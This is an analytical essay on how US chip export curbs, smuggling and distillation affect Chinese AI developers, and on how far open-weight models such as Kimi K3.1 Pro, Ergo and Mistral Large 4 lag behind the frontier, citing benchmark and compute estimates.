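Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is especially exposed to US chip curbs because it prefers to rent computing overseas. OODA Loop reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including advanced Blackwell chips. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said the training took place in Thailand. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot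 expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely.

A longer interval between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model launched as close to the frontier as before. Kimi K3 was about three months behind when Moonshot published its weights. If every model started three months behind and Moonshot released one every six months, the lag would grow to nine months before each new release and average six. With a release every 12 months, it would grow to 15 months and average nine. Smaller updates between releases would reduce these figures, while a shortage of chips could make each launch later and weaker. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible gap of up to nine months.

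*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The new rule probably can't explain the whole delay, because it only took effect in late November. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) also attributes the delay to new measures by OpenAI and Anthropic to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. The reports about both companies rely on unnamed sources and appeared only a week after the rule took effect, so they are forecasts rather than evidence of its effect.

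Smugglers also evade export controls. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

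Chinese chips can't yet replace American ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 unless Huawei gets foreign memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, which has argued for keeping US export controls, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. On these figures, China's supply of AI computing power over the next two years depends more on American policy and smuggling than on its own factories.

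### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models offer a test of whether only companies with enormous computing power can compete, because many of the best come from companies with far less. If only the largest companies could compete, the others should fall steadily further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public proprietary model first reached each open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

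The lag hasn't shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

The table adds estimates from Epoch AI; Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026); CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre; and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

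| Source | Period | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Mid-2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

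The choice of tests explains some of the spread. A model tuned to popular benchmarks will look closer to the frontier on them than on unfamiliar tasks. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute also found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed, with recent open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

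Measuring a lag in months can also make a gap look small. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its index, a gain that would take about seven months at the usual 14 points a year. The two figures probably differ because record scores rise in jumps. Comparisons with public models also understate how far behind a company is in building models. Anthropic already had a stronger unreleased model when it released Fable 5.1, which Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched.

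Whether open models catch up with closed ones depends on small differences in growth rates. Mozilla found that closed models had time horizons 1.74 times as long, but that open models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. METR's November update, which used different tasks, gave a doubling time of 3.6 months for leading public models. At that rate, the gap would slowly widen.

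#### Three cases

Kimi K3.1 Pro supports the view that a smaller company can come very close to the frontier. Moonshot AI built it by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. These are Moonshot's own figures, but *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis also placed the model above GPT-6 Astra and below Opus 5.5 on its main index at launch. The model cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5.

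Amazon's Ergo shows that owning chips doesn't guarantee a leading model. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI computing power, but its best open model is six months behind the frontier. Amazon may have used only a small part of its chips for Ergo, since it rents much of its capacity to customers such as Anthropic. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. If that is the cost per attempt, each task Ergo solved cost about an eighth as much. Many customers would prefer Ergo for work that is easy to check.

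Paris-based Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October. The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026) puts it in the same size class as Ergo, which has about 1.1 trillion parameters. A European company can evidently get the chips and money for a model that large, but a model's size is a poor guide to its ability or cost. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion parameters for each token and trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than 1% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

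### How followers save

A later developer can nearly match a frontier model with much less training compute. Epoch AI's data give Kimi K2.5 a score of 148 and about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 11 times as much. General improvement in training methods, at about threefold a year, would explain a factor of only 1.7 over that time. The remaining factor of nearly seven must have other causes, though part of it may be error, because Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative.

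Published research is one likely cause, because it spares later developers many failed experiments. They can also choose a cheaper design for an ability that others have already shown is possible.

Distillation saves more, because a model that trains on a stronger model's answers doesn't have to find good ones by trial and error, which takes many failed attempts for each success. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity fits the accusation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. One possible reason is that a student model can't learn to write attacks from a model whose safeguards prevent it from writing them. But Moonshot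 may also have trained Kimi K3 less on such tasks.

A follower that relies on the leaders' work in these ways can stay three months behind for years without being able to take the lead, and it may fall further behind if the leaders stop publishing or block distillation. A short lag is therefore good evidence that many companies can offer models nearly as good as the best, but weaker evidence that they could build those models on their own.

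### Working without frontier-scale computing

Universities once had some of the largest computers used for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the computing power had grown rapidly while the share held by governments and universities had shrunk. If past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power.

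A university with 1,000 H100s would need about 75 years to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run, at the chip utilisation assumed in the earlier example. It could repeat a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in five and a half months. A group of universities or a medium-sized country can therefore train a useful model, but it will be well behind the frontier by the time it is finished.

Reproducing another developer's model requires chips and the full recipe for its training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included this recipe. Researchers can inspect such a model's weights but can't retrain it to find out which data gave it a particular ability. A Swiss public consortium avoided this problem by training a national model on public supercomputers and releasing the weights, data and code.

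Much useful research needs little computing. Benaich describes a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits training code, runs a five-minute experiment and keeps any improvement, all on one chip. It can try about 120 ideas in a ten-hour night, although what helps a tiny model may not help a large one. Benaich also reports a study in which changing only the tools, context and feedback given to the open model GLM-5.1 raised its success rate on 100 programming tasks from 52.5% to 65.5%. A small team could make similar gains without training a model.

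Smaller firms can adapt open models to their own documents or to languages that large companies neglect, but running the best ones takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Most users will rent access to it from a hosting company. Smaller models soon catch up, however. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

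Attackers also benefit from open weights. In an Epoch AI experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open model GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. Developers can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

In practice, most governments choose between renting a closed model and running an open one. A closed model is usually better, but its owner can raise the price, restrict its use or, if the owner's government orders it, cut off a country. An open model keeps working but falls further behind unless its developer releases another. Governments can also test models they couldn't build, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, but they usually need the developer's permission to test anything beyond the public version of a closed model.
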